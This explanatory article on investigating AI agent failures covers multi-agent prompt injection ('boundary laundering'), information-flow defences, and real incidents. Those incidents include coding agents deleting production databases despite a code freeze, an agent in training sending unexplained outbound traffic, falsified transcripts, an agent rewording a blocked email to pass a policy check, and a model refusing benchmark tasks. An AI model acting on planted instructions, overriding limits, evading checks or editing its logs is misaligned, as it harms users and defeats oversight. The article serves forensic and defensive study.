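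The database agent and the orchestrator behaved correctly, because the planted text never reached their planning models. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, so the planted instruction reached its planning model, which added the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

They also prove that in any system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data into an agent's instructions. The proof assumes that the agents are flexible enough to carry out such requests.

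Multi-CaMeL splits every message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so outside data must be passed in the variables, which the receiving agent's planning model can't read. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering.

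An investigator should still be careful with the interpreter's labels. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the interpreter can miss some indirect dependencies and label a value as trusted even though untrusted data determined it.

### Agents that take requests from strangers

CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's instructions as trusted. That suits an assistant with one owner, but the shop's support agent takes requests from the public. A customer's message is both the instruction the agent should follow and where an attacker would plant text.

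For customer service, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest preventing the agent from accessing another customer's data during a session. The shop's database would then accept changes only to the logged-in customer's orders. It would reject the address change if the model had misread a different customer's message, or if an attacker had requested the change from their own account. The address could still go wrong if someone tricked the real customer into pasting a malicious prompt.

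The shop should add this limit to its other three, but it would help much more with prevention than with diagnosis. If all four limits fail equally often, they make every cause rarer by the same factor, as with the phone codes, so they no longer help to tell the causes apart.

### What the designs cost

Agents complete fewer tasks under these restrictions. In tests with GPT-4o by Costa and colleagues, an ordinary agent completed 98.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, while FIDES with its policies completed 52.5%. On office tasks, the figures were 75% and 59%. The policies were meant to cause many of the banking failures, because those tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid.

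Peters-Gill and colleagues published newer figures in October 2026. They tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, and on a version of AgentDojo with several agents. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Model | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL | Multi-agent AgentDojo, no CaMeL | Multi-agent AgentDojo, multi-CaMeL |
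|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.9% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

(Fable 5 refused more than half of the AgentDojo tasks, perhaps because they looked like a security test. Its figures for that benchmark cover only the 45 tasks it didn't refuse.)

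Peters-Gill and colleagues call the performance loss modest for the strongest models. That seems generous, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 each lost about 20 percentage points on one of the two benchmarks. But weaker models mostly lost far more, so the loss will probably keep shrinking as models improve.

Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. The restriction also introduced a new kind of error: an agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for a different machine or different dates. The parent agent had already written its program, so it continued with the wrong data. An investigator who finds a wrong answer under CaMeL should check for this error before blaming an attacker.

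These comparisons may overstate how much protection reduces an agent's usefulness, because few companies would let an unprotected agent take consequential actions without a person's approval. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, measured the share of AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks alone. FIDES finished 50.1%, and Prudentia, the researchers' successor to FIDES, finished 59.1%. Prudentia tells the model what the policies are, so the model can take them into account when planning.

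Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of text. If an email contains ten to-do items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But endorsing untrusted text makes it trusted, so an injection that the user overlooked in the email could then determine which actions the agent takes. The investigator therefore needs to know what the user endorsed.

Planning ahead is harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, since it usually decides each click from what it sees. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the model write a plan with branches for everything that might appear. This kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. An attacker could still use misleading screen content to steer the agent into a harmful branch, such as one that opens a malicious website.

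In *SPIDES* (2026), the operator labels the elements of each web page, and the system checks every browser action against the labels. No attack succeeded with any of five models, and the agents still completed most tasks. The result depends on correct labels, so an investigator should check the labels first.

Labels also tend to get stricter over time, because anything derived from restricted data becomes restricted too. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated this with different numbers and arrangements of agents in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). The arrangement made a large difference, but none of the designs fully prevented this tightening. Somebody eventually has to relax a label, and an investigator should treat that decision as another possible cause.

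### Three cases

Real incidents show that the limit that would have prevented the harm is often different from the one that would have settled its cause.

**Replit.** Read-only access to the live database would have prevented the July 2025 deletion, even though the agent ignored the code freeze. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company was separating development databases from live ones, which would also have prevented it. No one has suggested that planted text was involved, so barring untrusted text from choosing actions wouldn't have saved the data, but it would have let an investigator rule out an injection without reading everything that the agent had read. Fixed versions would likewise have ruled out a recent update, though an update probably wasn't the main cause, since newer models often deleted the records too when Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident.

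In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a small website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, when a command from the agent wiped the systems behind DataTalks.Club, his course platform. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his newsletter alexeyondata.

The command was for Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records which ones it manages in a "state file". According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424*, somebody restored an outdated state file, and the agent was then able to run the destroy command, which deletes the resources listed in that file. The command removed the network, the servers, the database and its automatic backups. Fortune (2026) traced the problem to a setup mistake on a new laptop, because of which the automation could not distinguish the live systems from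 duplicates that were safe to delete. AWS later restored a backup.

A key that could delete only the new website's resources, or a separate AWS account for the new site, would have prevented the loss whatever the state file contained. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reported that Claude had advised against having the two sites share infrastructure, but Grigorev overruled it. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he took responsibility and argued that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

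Clearing the agent's memory would not have helped, because the outdated information was in a file. A separate credential for the agent would only have confirmed that the agent, rather than Grigorev, ran the command, which nobody disputed. In such cases, it is often unclear who or what authorised the action. Solozobov cites the Replit and DataTalks.Club deletions as incidents where the destructive action is well documented, but no single record shows its authorisation.

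In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour AWS interruption in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI. It said that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem, and that the interruption affected only the service customers use to track their spending, in one region.

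The two accounts are compatible. In a fault tree, Kiro's decision and the excessive access would belong to the same cut set, because neither would have caused the interruption alone. A narrower role for the agent would have prevented the harm, and approval by a second engineer might have prevented it too. Amazon said it had since introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

Whether to blame the agent depends on whether an engineer with the same access would have been as likely to delete the environment. Amazon is right that a person could have done it, but that doesn't show it was as likely. A separate credential for Kiro wouldn't settle this, because both sides agree that Kiro made the change. Fixed model and prompt versions would help more, because Amazon could then give Kiro the same task many times in a copy of the environment and count how often it deleted everything.

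## Records and credentials that show what an agent did

In the Kiro case, both sides agreed that the agent had made the change. More often, the investigator has to establish this from logs, and sometimes the most useful finding is that there is no entry. If the support agent's log has no address change for the night in question, the investigator can conclude that the agent didn't make one only if it had no way to change an address without leaving an entry. Limits help in a second way by removing such unrecorded routes, so that a missing entry is evidence that the agent didn't take the action.

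### When a missing entry means something

Suppose four routes lead to the address field in the shop's order database:

- the support agent's address tool, which logs every call
- the returns agent's general database tool, which logs nothing
- a nightly script that imports corrections from the courier
- the administrator's console

The support agent's log has no call to the address tool for this order, so the agent didn't use that tool to make the change. The log doesn't rule out other causes, including the support agent asking the returns agent to make the change.

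Now suppose the shop gives the only key that allows changes to the address field to one small program, the address service. The agents, the script and the administrators all have to send their changes through it, and it logs each one. An order with no entry in the log should still have its original address. If the address has changed, either somebody bypassed the service or the log lost an entry, and both possibilities are specific enough to check.

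Suppose the investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the support agent made the change. Finding no log entry lowers that probability to 23% if the log would record 70% of the changes the agent could make, and to 1% if it would record 99%. Adding more detail to the entries of a log that records 70% wouldn't have the same effect, because the other 30% of changes would still be missing.

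The service should also log each request before making the change and log the result afterwards. Logging only afterwards would leave a change with no entry if the service crashed between the two steps, and logging only beforehand would leave some entries for changes that never happened. The shop can then check the log every morning by comparing the addresses in the database with the previous day's backup. If an order's address has changed but the log has no entry for it, the shop learns before any customer complains that addresses can still be changed without going through the service.

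The same ambiguity arises within a single run. A transcript may contain no human approval because nobody approved the action or because the program doesn't record approvals. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, but they treat measuring such gaps as an open problem.

### What digital forensics already does

Investigators of ordinary computer incidents have settled procedures. The guide SP 800-86 (2006), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work into four phases:

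1. **Collection.** The investigator copies the order database, the transcripts and the firewall log without altering them. They also compute a hash of each copy, a short fingerprint that would change if anybody edited the file.
2. **Examination.** They extract what is relevant, such as every entry that mentions the order or the shared key.
3. **Analysis.** They build a timeline and compare it with the five explanations.
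4. **Reporting.** They set out what they found, how they found it and what remains uncertain.

None of this helps if the shop never kept the records. Robert Rowlingson's *A Ten Step Process for Forensic Readiness* (2004) deals with what an organisation should do beforehand, so that it can use digital evidence at a reasonable cost. In condensed form, the steps are:

1. Define the situations in which the business would need digital evidence.
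2. Identify the available sources and types of evidence.
3. Decide which evidence to collect.
4. Set up a secure way to gather it that would stand up in court.
5. Write a policy for storing and handling it.
6. Aim monitoring at detecting and deterring major incidents.
7. Specify when to escalate to a full investigation.
8. Train staff in their part in handling evidence.
9. Document a case, based on the evidence, that describes the incident and its impact.
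10. Have lawyers review the case before the organisation acts on it.

Most of this is preparation. At the shop, the first step might have produced the sentence "a customer denies asking for an address change". Anyone who then listed the evidence for that situation would have noticed that two agents shared a key. Hard limits make the second and third steps easier, because a company with only one way to change the address field has to collect one log instead of four.

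### What agents add

Gruber and Hilgert sort the evidence that an agent leaves into five kinds. The table gives their examples from OpenClaw.

| Kind of evidence | What it helps establish | Where OpenClaw keeps it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | How the agent arrived at an action | Reasoning text in the transcripts | Some model providers return only a summary |
| Identity and configuration | What the agent was and could do | Settings, credentials and backups of earlier settings | Available tools have to be inferred |
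| Knowledge | What the agent knew | Memory files and a profile of the user | Files may have changed since the incident |
| Communication | Who told the agent what | Messages and attachments | Transcripts include material the user never saw |
| Actions | What the agent did | Tool calls, results and scheduled jobs | The same request can leave different traces |

These categories of evidence are useful as a checklist. Gruber and Hilgert applied them to an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for running several agents together, and found nothing in the reasoning and action categories. The earlier researchers hadn't treated either as a category of evidence, and AutoGen no longer had runtime logging.

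OpenClaw keeps a runtime log as well as its transcripts, and the two overlap. If a tool call appears in the log but not in the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript. But OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours when it starts up, so an investigator who learns on Monday about an incident on Friday may have no log to compare with the transcript.

How much of this evidence an investigator can use depends on their access. In the imaginary case of the financial adviser agent, Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the developer a white-box investigator, the deploying firm a grey-box investigator and the regulator a black-box investigator. The three reach different conclusions:

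- The developer links the bad advice to poisoned training examples, with high confidence.
- The deploying firm finds that the suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the transaction checks ran as configured. That supports a finding of medium confidence.
- The regulator can show a pattern of harmful advice but can't separate a fault in the model from a fault in its inputs. By the time it investigates, the developer has already updated the model.

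Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears. The state of the processors running the model may last only until the next request. The exact text that the model received usually disappears next, unless somebody logged it. Logs and document stores last longer, and the model's weights and training data last longest. The developer usually holds the durable evidence, while the company that suffered the harm may have had access only to evidence that has since disappeared. The shop has little control over the weights, but it can save the text its program assembles for the model.

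It also needs to know which model received that text. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the version, settings and retrieved data that produced it. No standard form of this exists, so for now customers mostly have to trust the version name the provider reports.

Collecting every record isn't enough. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, catalogued the traces that AI systems leave from design to use and found that many have no established method of analysis.

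### What to record

For the shop's purposes, the following records matter most. Each should carry a timestamp and an identifier for the run.

| Record | What the investigator can determine from it |
|---|---|
| The exact input to the model, with the source of each part | Whether it contained a planted instruction or a stale note |
| Tool calls with all their parameters | Which order the agent changed, and to what |
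| Results, including errors | Whether the call worked, and what the model saw next |
| Versions of the model, prompt and tools | Whether a recent update could be responsible |
| The limits in force | What the agent could not have done at that moment |
| Denied attempts and approvals | Whether an action followed a refusal, and who allowed it |

Existing logs often lack much of the information needed to check what an agent did. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to check agent records automatically against rules about the order of events. The records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the checker could only flag risky types of action.

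One missing field can make it impossible to tell from a log whether an agent followed a rule. Suppose a shop's rule is "no address change without the account holder's approval". If the shop logs every change in detail but doesn't log approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether any of the changes followed the rule. Nian and colleagues prove this in general form and give such cases their own verdict, "undecidable", alongside "comply" and "violate". They concede that the result isn't deep, but it matters in practice because engineers choose the fields long before they know what an investigator will ask.

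Companies are probably most likely to leave out records of denied attempts, because the blocked action never happened. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that sends an email containing information it shouldn't have disclosed. The log shows a database query and an email, but not that a policy check blocked the agent's first version, that the agent reworded it, and that a person approved the second. Without a record of the refusal, an investigator can't tell an ordinary run from an attempt to get around the check.

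Refusals can also help distinguish causes that otherwise look alike. With the shop's original three limits in place, each failing 1% of the time, misreadings accounted for 54% of wrong address changes and injections for 45%. Suppose, using invented rates, that an agent following planted instructions is refused at least once 40% of the time, because the attacker doesn't know what the shop permits, while an agent that misreads a request is refused only 2% of the time. A refusal in that night's log then raises the probability of an injection to about 94%. If the shop logs refusals and there are none that night, the probability falls to about a third.

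### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that "the record is produced by the suspects". An agent's transcript usually comes from the program that runs the agent, often on a machine where the agent can edit files. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face included falsified transcripts. The shop should therefore check transcripts against the address service's log, kept on a machine that no agent can reach, and treat the log as authoritative.

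Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on four levels:

- **Level 0:** anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.
- **Level 1:** nobody can delete or reorder entries, but nothing ties the entries together cryptographically.
- **Level 2:** each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on.
- **Level 3:** the recorder also signs the entries with a secret key, so an outsider can verify them without trusting the system that stores them.

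If only a chain of hashes protects a log, an intruder who controls the whole log can edit an entry and recompute every hash after it. They can't do that unnoticed if the shop regularly sends the latest hash to another company. A signature helps only while the agent can't access the signing key.

A correctly signed log may still be incomplete, so Sardianos and colleagues want each recorded channel to number its entries. If the log skips from 4,817 to 4,819, somebody removed an entry or the recorder failed to store it. Numbering can't reveal an action that bypassed the recorder, so routes around the recorder still have to be closed. It also can't reveal that entries were cut from the end of the log, unless the recorder regularly reports its latest number elsewhere.

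The organisation that keeps a record may be dishonest. Sardianos and colleagues argue that no organisation can solve this alone, and that independent organisations should keep separate records for an investigator to compare. The shop could compare its log with the courier's record of the addresses it received. Subpostmasters had no second record, because Fujitsu ran the system and held the detailed audit data.

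### Tested tools and untested designs

*Auditable Agents* and *HANSARD* both propose that companies design agents so that their actions can be investigated. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, their program that checks each tool call before it runs and then allows it, blocks it or asks a person. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos and colleagues describe their work as "an architecture, not a system", and have tested none of it.

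| Function | Aegis | HANSARD |
|---|---|---|
| Recording actions | Built and tested at the tool call | Proposed for model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegation |
| Making edits detectable | Built, with signed and chained entries | Proposed |
| Making omissions detectable | Not covered | Proposed, through numbered entries |
| Tracing delegation | Partly built, records the immediate caller | Proposed, through a graph of who acted for whom |
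| Complete investigation of one incident | Not attempted | Not attempted |

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the attacks themselves, and a sample that small is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. Aegis also wrongly blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, it would wrongly block about 24 calls a day for an agent that makes 2,000 harmless calls daily, which is a good reason to record what the agent was trying to do in each blocked call.

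The most useful result is probably the speed. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each call, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds longer. A model often takes seconds to respond, so a company can't plausibly claim that such checks and records would make its agent too slow. Storage and privacy are better objections. The shop's log would hold customers' addresses and messages, and Nian and colleagues haven't shown how to reconcile detailed records with data-protection rules that require companies to keep as little personal data as possible.

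Nian and colleagues also tested what an investigator can recover when the logs are gone. Their method puts a faint statistical pattern into the words each agent generates, so someone with the right key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. It attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in groups of four to six agents. In a harder test without agent identifiers, it attributed only 22% to 24% correctly. The method can't show whether an agent broke a rule, so it is a poor substitute for a log.

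HANSARD's more original ideas concern what an investigator may conclude. Before the agents start work, the company signs a statement of which channels it records and which it doesn't, so an investigator can later tell whether missing evidence was lost or never recorded. The design also sets a minimum standard of evidence for each conclusion. With only a protected log from one source, an investigator can describe what the log recorded but go no further. Saying what caused the harm also requires re-running the incident with something changed, and naming a responsible person or company requires independent records as well.

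Sardianos and colleagues worry especially about "attribution laundering", where several agents share out a harmful act so that no single one seems necessary. They propose a measure of it. Let v(S) be the probability that removing the agents in group S would have prevented the harm, and let A be all the agents. Then

ρ = (v(A) − the sum of v for each agent alone) / v(A)

Suppose the shop's two agents both read a planted message, and either would have changed the address if the other hadn't. Removing one doesn't prevent the harm, so v is 0 for each, but removing both does, so ρ is 1. If instead the support agent had to ask and the returns agent had to act, removing either one would have prevented the harm, so v is 1 for each and ρ is (1 − 2)/1, or −1. When ρ is high, the investigator should stop looking for a single culprit. But a company that runs a spare agent for reliability would also get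 a high value, and nobody has yet worked out where to set the threshold.

Other proposals address parts of the same problem. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes connecting inputs, tool calls, stored data and outside effects in one graph, so that an auditor can trace the chain from a suspicious message to the damage it caused. *NovaFabric* (2026) proposes a portable, tamper-evident record of a whole session that can be used to re-run it, and argues that most alternatives offer only some of these features.

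### One credential for each run

A complete log still has to identify the right actor. Suppose the address service records that the shared key was used to change the address at 2:30, but the two agents had 64 conversations under that key during the night. The log doesn't show which conversation was responsible. Timestamps might narrow the list to the eight active at that moment, which still leaves three bits of uncertainty. If each conversation had its own key, the log entry alone would identify the one responsible.

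When runs share a key, the log never contains this information, so the shop can't recover it later by studying the log. The shop also can't cancel the key for one suspicious run without stopping every other run that uses it. If the agent uses an employee's login, its actions look like the employee's, just as Fujitsu's changes looked like the subpostmasters'.

Sharing is common. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite survey figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. They distinguish four things that an agent's "identity" can mean, and an investigator may need all of them:

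- the **model**, meaning the trained weights
- the **agent**, meaning the configuration, including its instructions and tools
- the **workload**, meaning the particular process that was running
- the **delegation**, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf it acted

A key for each run identifies the workload, and the shop can use its version records to link that workload to a model and configuration. The shop also needs a record of which customer the agent is acting for. When a customer logs in and starts a conversation, the shop could issue a key that names the customer, covers only that customer's orders and expires when the conversation ends. If the log shows one customer's run trying to change another customer's order, the investigator can start reading there, even if the database refused the change.

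This gets harder when one agent passes work to another. If the support agent asks the returns agent for help, the log may record only the returns agent. The returns agent's key should still identify the original customer and allow no more than the support agent's key did. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use that can verify a chain of several handoffs. OAuth 2.0, the common standard for letting a program act for a user, handles a single handoff well. For now, the shop could pass the customer's session number with every request and have the address service reject requests without one.

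A credential identifies the run it was issued to, but not who used it or why. An agent that has read a planted instruction presents the same valid key as before, and if someone steals the key during the run, their actions appear in the log under that run. A short expiry time limits how long a stolen key works, but investigators still need the run's input and transcript to find the planted instruction.

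### Matching two records in the ROME incident

The ROME training incident shows what an investigator can do with two incomplete records. Alibaba Cloud's firewall recorded suspicious traffic leaving the training servers, but not which of the many training episodes it came from. The training records contained every episode's tool calls, but nobody had reason to search them for a security problem. *Let It Flow* reports that the first warning came from security monitoring, not from the measurements the team used to follow the training.

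The two records were linked only by time, and a match in time is weaker evidence the more often the agent was running code. Suppose the team compares ten bursts of traffic with the training records, and all ten fall within episodes in which the agent was running code. If such episodes fill 30% of the day, the chance of this happening by accident is about 6 in a million. If they fill 95% of the day, the chance is about 60%.

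The team therefore checked the model's logs for those episodes as well as the timing, and found the agent starting the tool calls and running the code that led to the traffic. This positive evidence counts against both of the team's original suspicions. A misconfigured firewall might have let the traffic out, but it wouldn't have produced the tool calls. An outside intruder would normally have left no matching calls in the agent's own records.

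The firewall's record was valuable because it didn't depend on the agent or on the team's assumptions about the sandbox. If each episode had used its own credential or network address, the first alert would have pointed to an episode, and the team could probably have found the source much faster. The team later went through the logs of the whole dataset to classify similar behaviour. It also listed manipulating logs among the kinds of deception a trustworthy agent should avoid.

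### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this record-keeping compulsory for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The shop's support agent would probably not count as one, but an agent that screens job applicants would. The main duties are:

- **Automatic logs (Article 12).** The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, in enough detail to trace how it functioned and identify risks.
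- **Keeping them (Articles 19 and 26).** Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- **Reporting serious incidents (Article 73).** The provider must tell the authorities once it has established that the system caused the incident or reasonably likely did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
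- **Deployers' reports (Article 26).** A company that uses the system and identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities.

Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident also may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. An engineer who fixes the prompt and restarts the agent before then could destroy evidence and break the law.

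These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed most of them. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act: when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the obligations of providers and deployers now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes a narrower delay, covering most of the obligations in Chapter III. That chapter contains the logging duties, but the reporting duty is in Article 73, which is in Chapter IX, so a provider should take advice before assuming that both start on the same date.

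Sardianos and colleagues point out that six months is a short time to keep logs, because intruders can go unnoticed for long periods and lawsuits take years. They suggest keeping the logs' hashes for years even if the company deletes the contents sooner. A hash can't restore a deleted log, but it can show whether a surviving copy is genuine. Article 12 also doesn't explicitly require the log to record denied attempts or be stored where the agent can't access it, so a company could probably comply and still be unable to say what a missing entry means.

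## Re-running a failure to learn why the model acted

Suppose the shop's log shows that the support agent changed the address at 2:30 in the morning. According to the transcript, the agent had just read a message from another customer, a small business that was moving. The message gave the new address and ended "please use this for all open orders". The agent then applied that address to somebody else's order. The message looks like the cause, but the agent had also read a long list of orders and an old policy page, and either might have confused it.

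The investigator can test this by running the agent again without the message. Engineers call this a replay, which means running an agent again from a saved state, either unchanged or with one factor altered. Hard limits help here in a third way, because a faithful replay needs a copy of everything that affected the original run, and limits leave fewer things to copy.

### Changing one thing at a time

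A replay of the address change would go like this:

1. The investigator restores the order database and the agent's files to their state just before the message arrived.
2. They load the transcript up to that point, with the same model version, instructions and tools.
3. They let the agent continue 100 times, restoring the saved state before each run, and count how often it changes the wrong order.
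4. They do the same 100 times with the message removed.

Suppose the agent changes the wrong order in 20 of 100 runs with the message and in 2 of 100 without it. The difference is 18 percentage points. Its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in such a difference, is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 100) ≈ 0.042

or 4.2 points. A difference of about 4 standard errors would almost never arise by chance, so the message matters. The true difference is probably between 10 and 26 points.

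The two rates also help explain the original failure. Out of every 20 failures with the message, at most about 2 would have happened without it. So if the replay matches the conditions of that night, there is at least a 90% chance that the agent would have left the order alone without the message.

Even 10 runs without a failure prove little, since an agent that fails 20% of the time has an 11% chance of producing them. Testing many possible causes can also produce false positives. If the investigator removes 40 items one at a time and none of them matters, there is still about an 87% chance that at least one removal will show a difference of two standard errors. Any effect found this way needs a second test with fresh runs.

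Removing the message also doesn't show what was wrong with it, because the shop's two leading explanations, a misreading and a prompt injection, both involve the message. To tell them apart, the investigator can write a third version that keeps the new address but leaves out the request about open orders. If the failure rate drops to 2%, the agent was following the request. If it stays at 20%, the agent was probably mixing up two customers' details. No replay can show whether the person who wrote the message was attacking the shop or writing carelessly.

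Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody should blame an agent's failure on something in its history without evidence from such a test. Somebody who only reads a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that happened to be there as well. They describe four kinds of edit:

- repairing an earlier error
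- attributing the same text to a different source
- substituting harmless text of the same length
- inserting an error that wasn't there

The harmless text is a useful control for the shop because deleting a message also shortens the input, which alone could change the agent's behaviour. The source of a text can also matter a great deal. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which changing only who appeared to have made a false claim shifted the rate at which models explicitly corrected it by 23 to 93 percentage points.

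To measure the message's full effect, the investigator also has to restart the run from a point before it arrived. Suppose the agent read the message, added a comment to the order saying "customer is moving", and changed the address ten minutes later. If the investigator restores the state after the comment and deletes only the message, the comment will still mislead the agent, and the message will look harmless.

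Testing a single decision takes less compute than rerunning the whole task. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) holds everything before a decision fixed, edits only what the model sees, and compares samples of the next action. This avoids the problem that full reruns can diverge later for unrelated reasons, but it misses failures that take several steps to develop.

### What has to be restored

If the support agent can reach only the order database and its own files, the investigator can restore both from copies. If it also consulted a courier's live tracking page, that page has since changed, and the courier can't restore it. A recording of the page helps only as long as the replayed agent requests the same page. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating the motives behind a model's actions, suggests using a language model to simulate the missing replies, which is workable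 but less faithful. Live tools also make replays dangerous, since 100 replays of an agent with a working email account could send 100 emails.

Even in a closed environment, two runs from the same starting point will often differ. The table lists the main reasons.

| Source of variation | Why the run changes | What the investigator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The program picks each word partly at random | Run the agent many times and compare rates |
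| Batching | The provider's computers round numbers differently depending on how many requests they process together | Treat it as more randomness, or run an open model on a private machine |
| A new model version | The provider has updated or withdrawn the model | Replay soon, on the exact version |
| Live services | Outside systems give different replies | Use recorded or simulated replies |
| Hidden state | The saved copy leaves something out | Compare an unedited replay with the original run |

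Batching can also change what a model writes when a request is repeated. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can affect the answer. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider processes many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions inside the model. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the text may then differ. Citing 2025 work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that this happens even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely word. Shah got exact repeats from a model on a local machine that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not get exact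 repeats from the one hosted model service they tried.

An investigator who compares failure rates doesn't need exact repeats. Sampling and batching affect the runs with and without the message in the same way, so they add noise but don't bias the comparison. A new model version is a more serious problem because it can change the failure rate itself.

Hidden state is easy to miss, even with a check. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and continued each one with a fixed script instead of a model. Five restored copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies were missing the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every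 copy matched the original. The final score was the same throughout, so an investigator who compared only outcomes, or only the copies with each other, would have missed the differences.

The choice of what to compare also affects how faithful a replay looks. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone and web apps. With the original settings, 42 runs matched on printed text, database changes and test verdict. When they also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the gap was trivial, because it came from varying expiry times in the printed text. When they compared only database changes and verdicts, 66 runs matched with the original settings and 70 with the added resets.

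But restored environments can differ even when all three measures match. In one case, both methods passed every check, but the restored environments held different login tokens. When Liu and Lu then ran the same extra program in each, it could edit a playlist in one but was denied in the other. Each additional service an agent can use is another place where such a discrepancy can occur, which is a good reason to prefer a small environment to a thorough snapshot of a large one.

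### Finding the step that mattered

The shop's investigator had an obvious suspect. When a 60-step transcript has none, somebody first has to find where the run went wrong.

*Causal Agent Replay* is a program that looks for the decisive step by experiment. For each step, it leaves everything earlier unchanged, has the model choose again, and runs the agent forward many times. It can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or swap the model.

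Re-running from an early step can make that step look like the cause of a failure that a later step produced. Suppose the support agent opened the inbox, looked up the orders, decided which one to change, called the address tool and wrote a confirmation. If the run restarts from the first step, the model redoes every later step too, including the decision. The failure rate falls from 100% in the original run to 20%, so opening the inbox looks like the cause. Re-running from the second or third step also gives 20%, but from the fourth step the rate stays close to 100% because the agent has already decided. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which re-running still makes a clear difference, which Shah calls the point of commitment. In this example it is the decision, which the tool call only carried out.

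Another problem arises when a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, as in one of Shah's tests. Judging from the figures, each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the model chooses again. Redoing one step lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, so each step seems to account for 70 points. Together that makes 140 points, but redoing both steps lowers the rate by only 91 points, to 9%.

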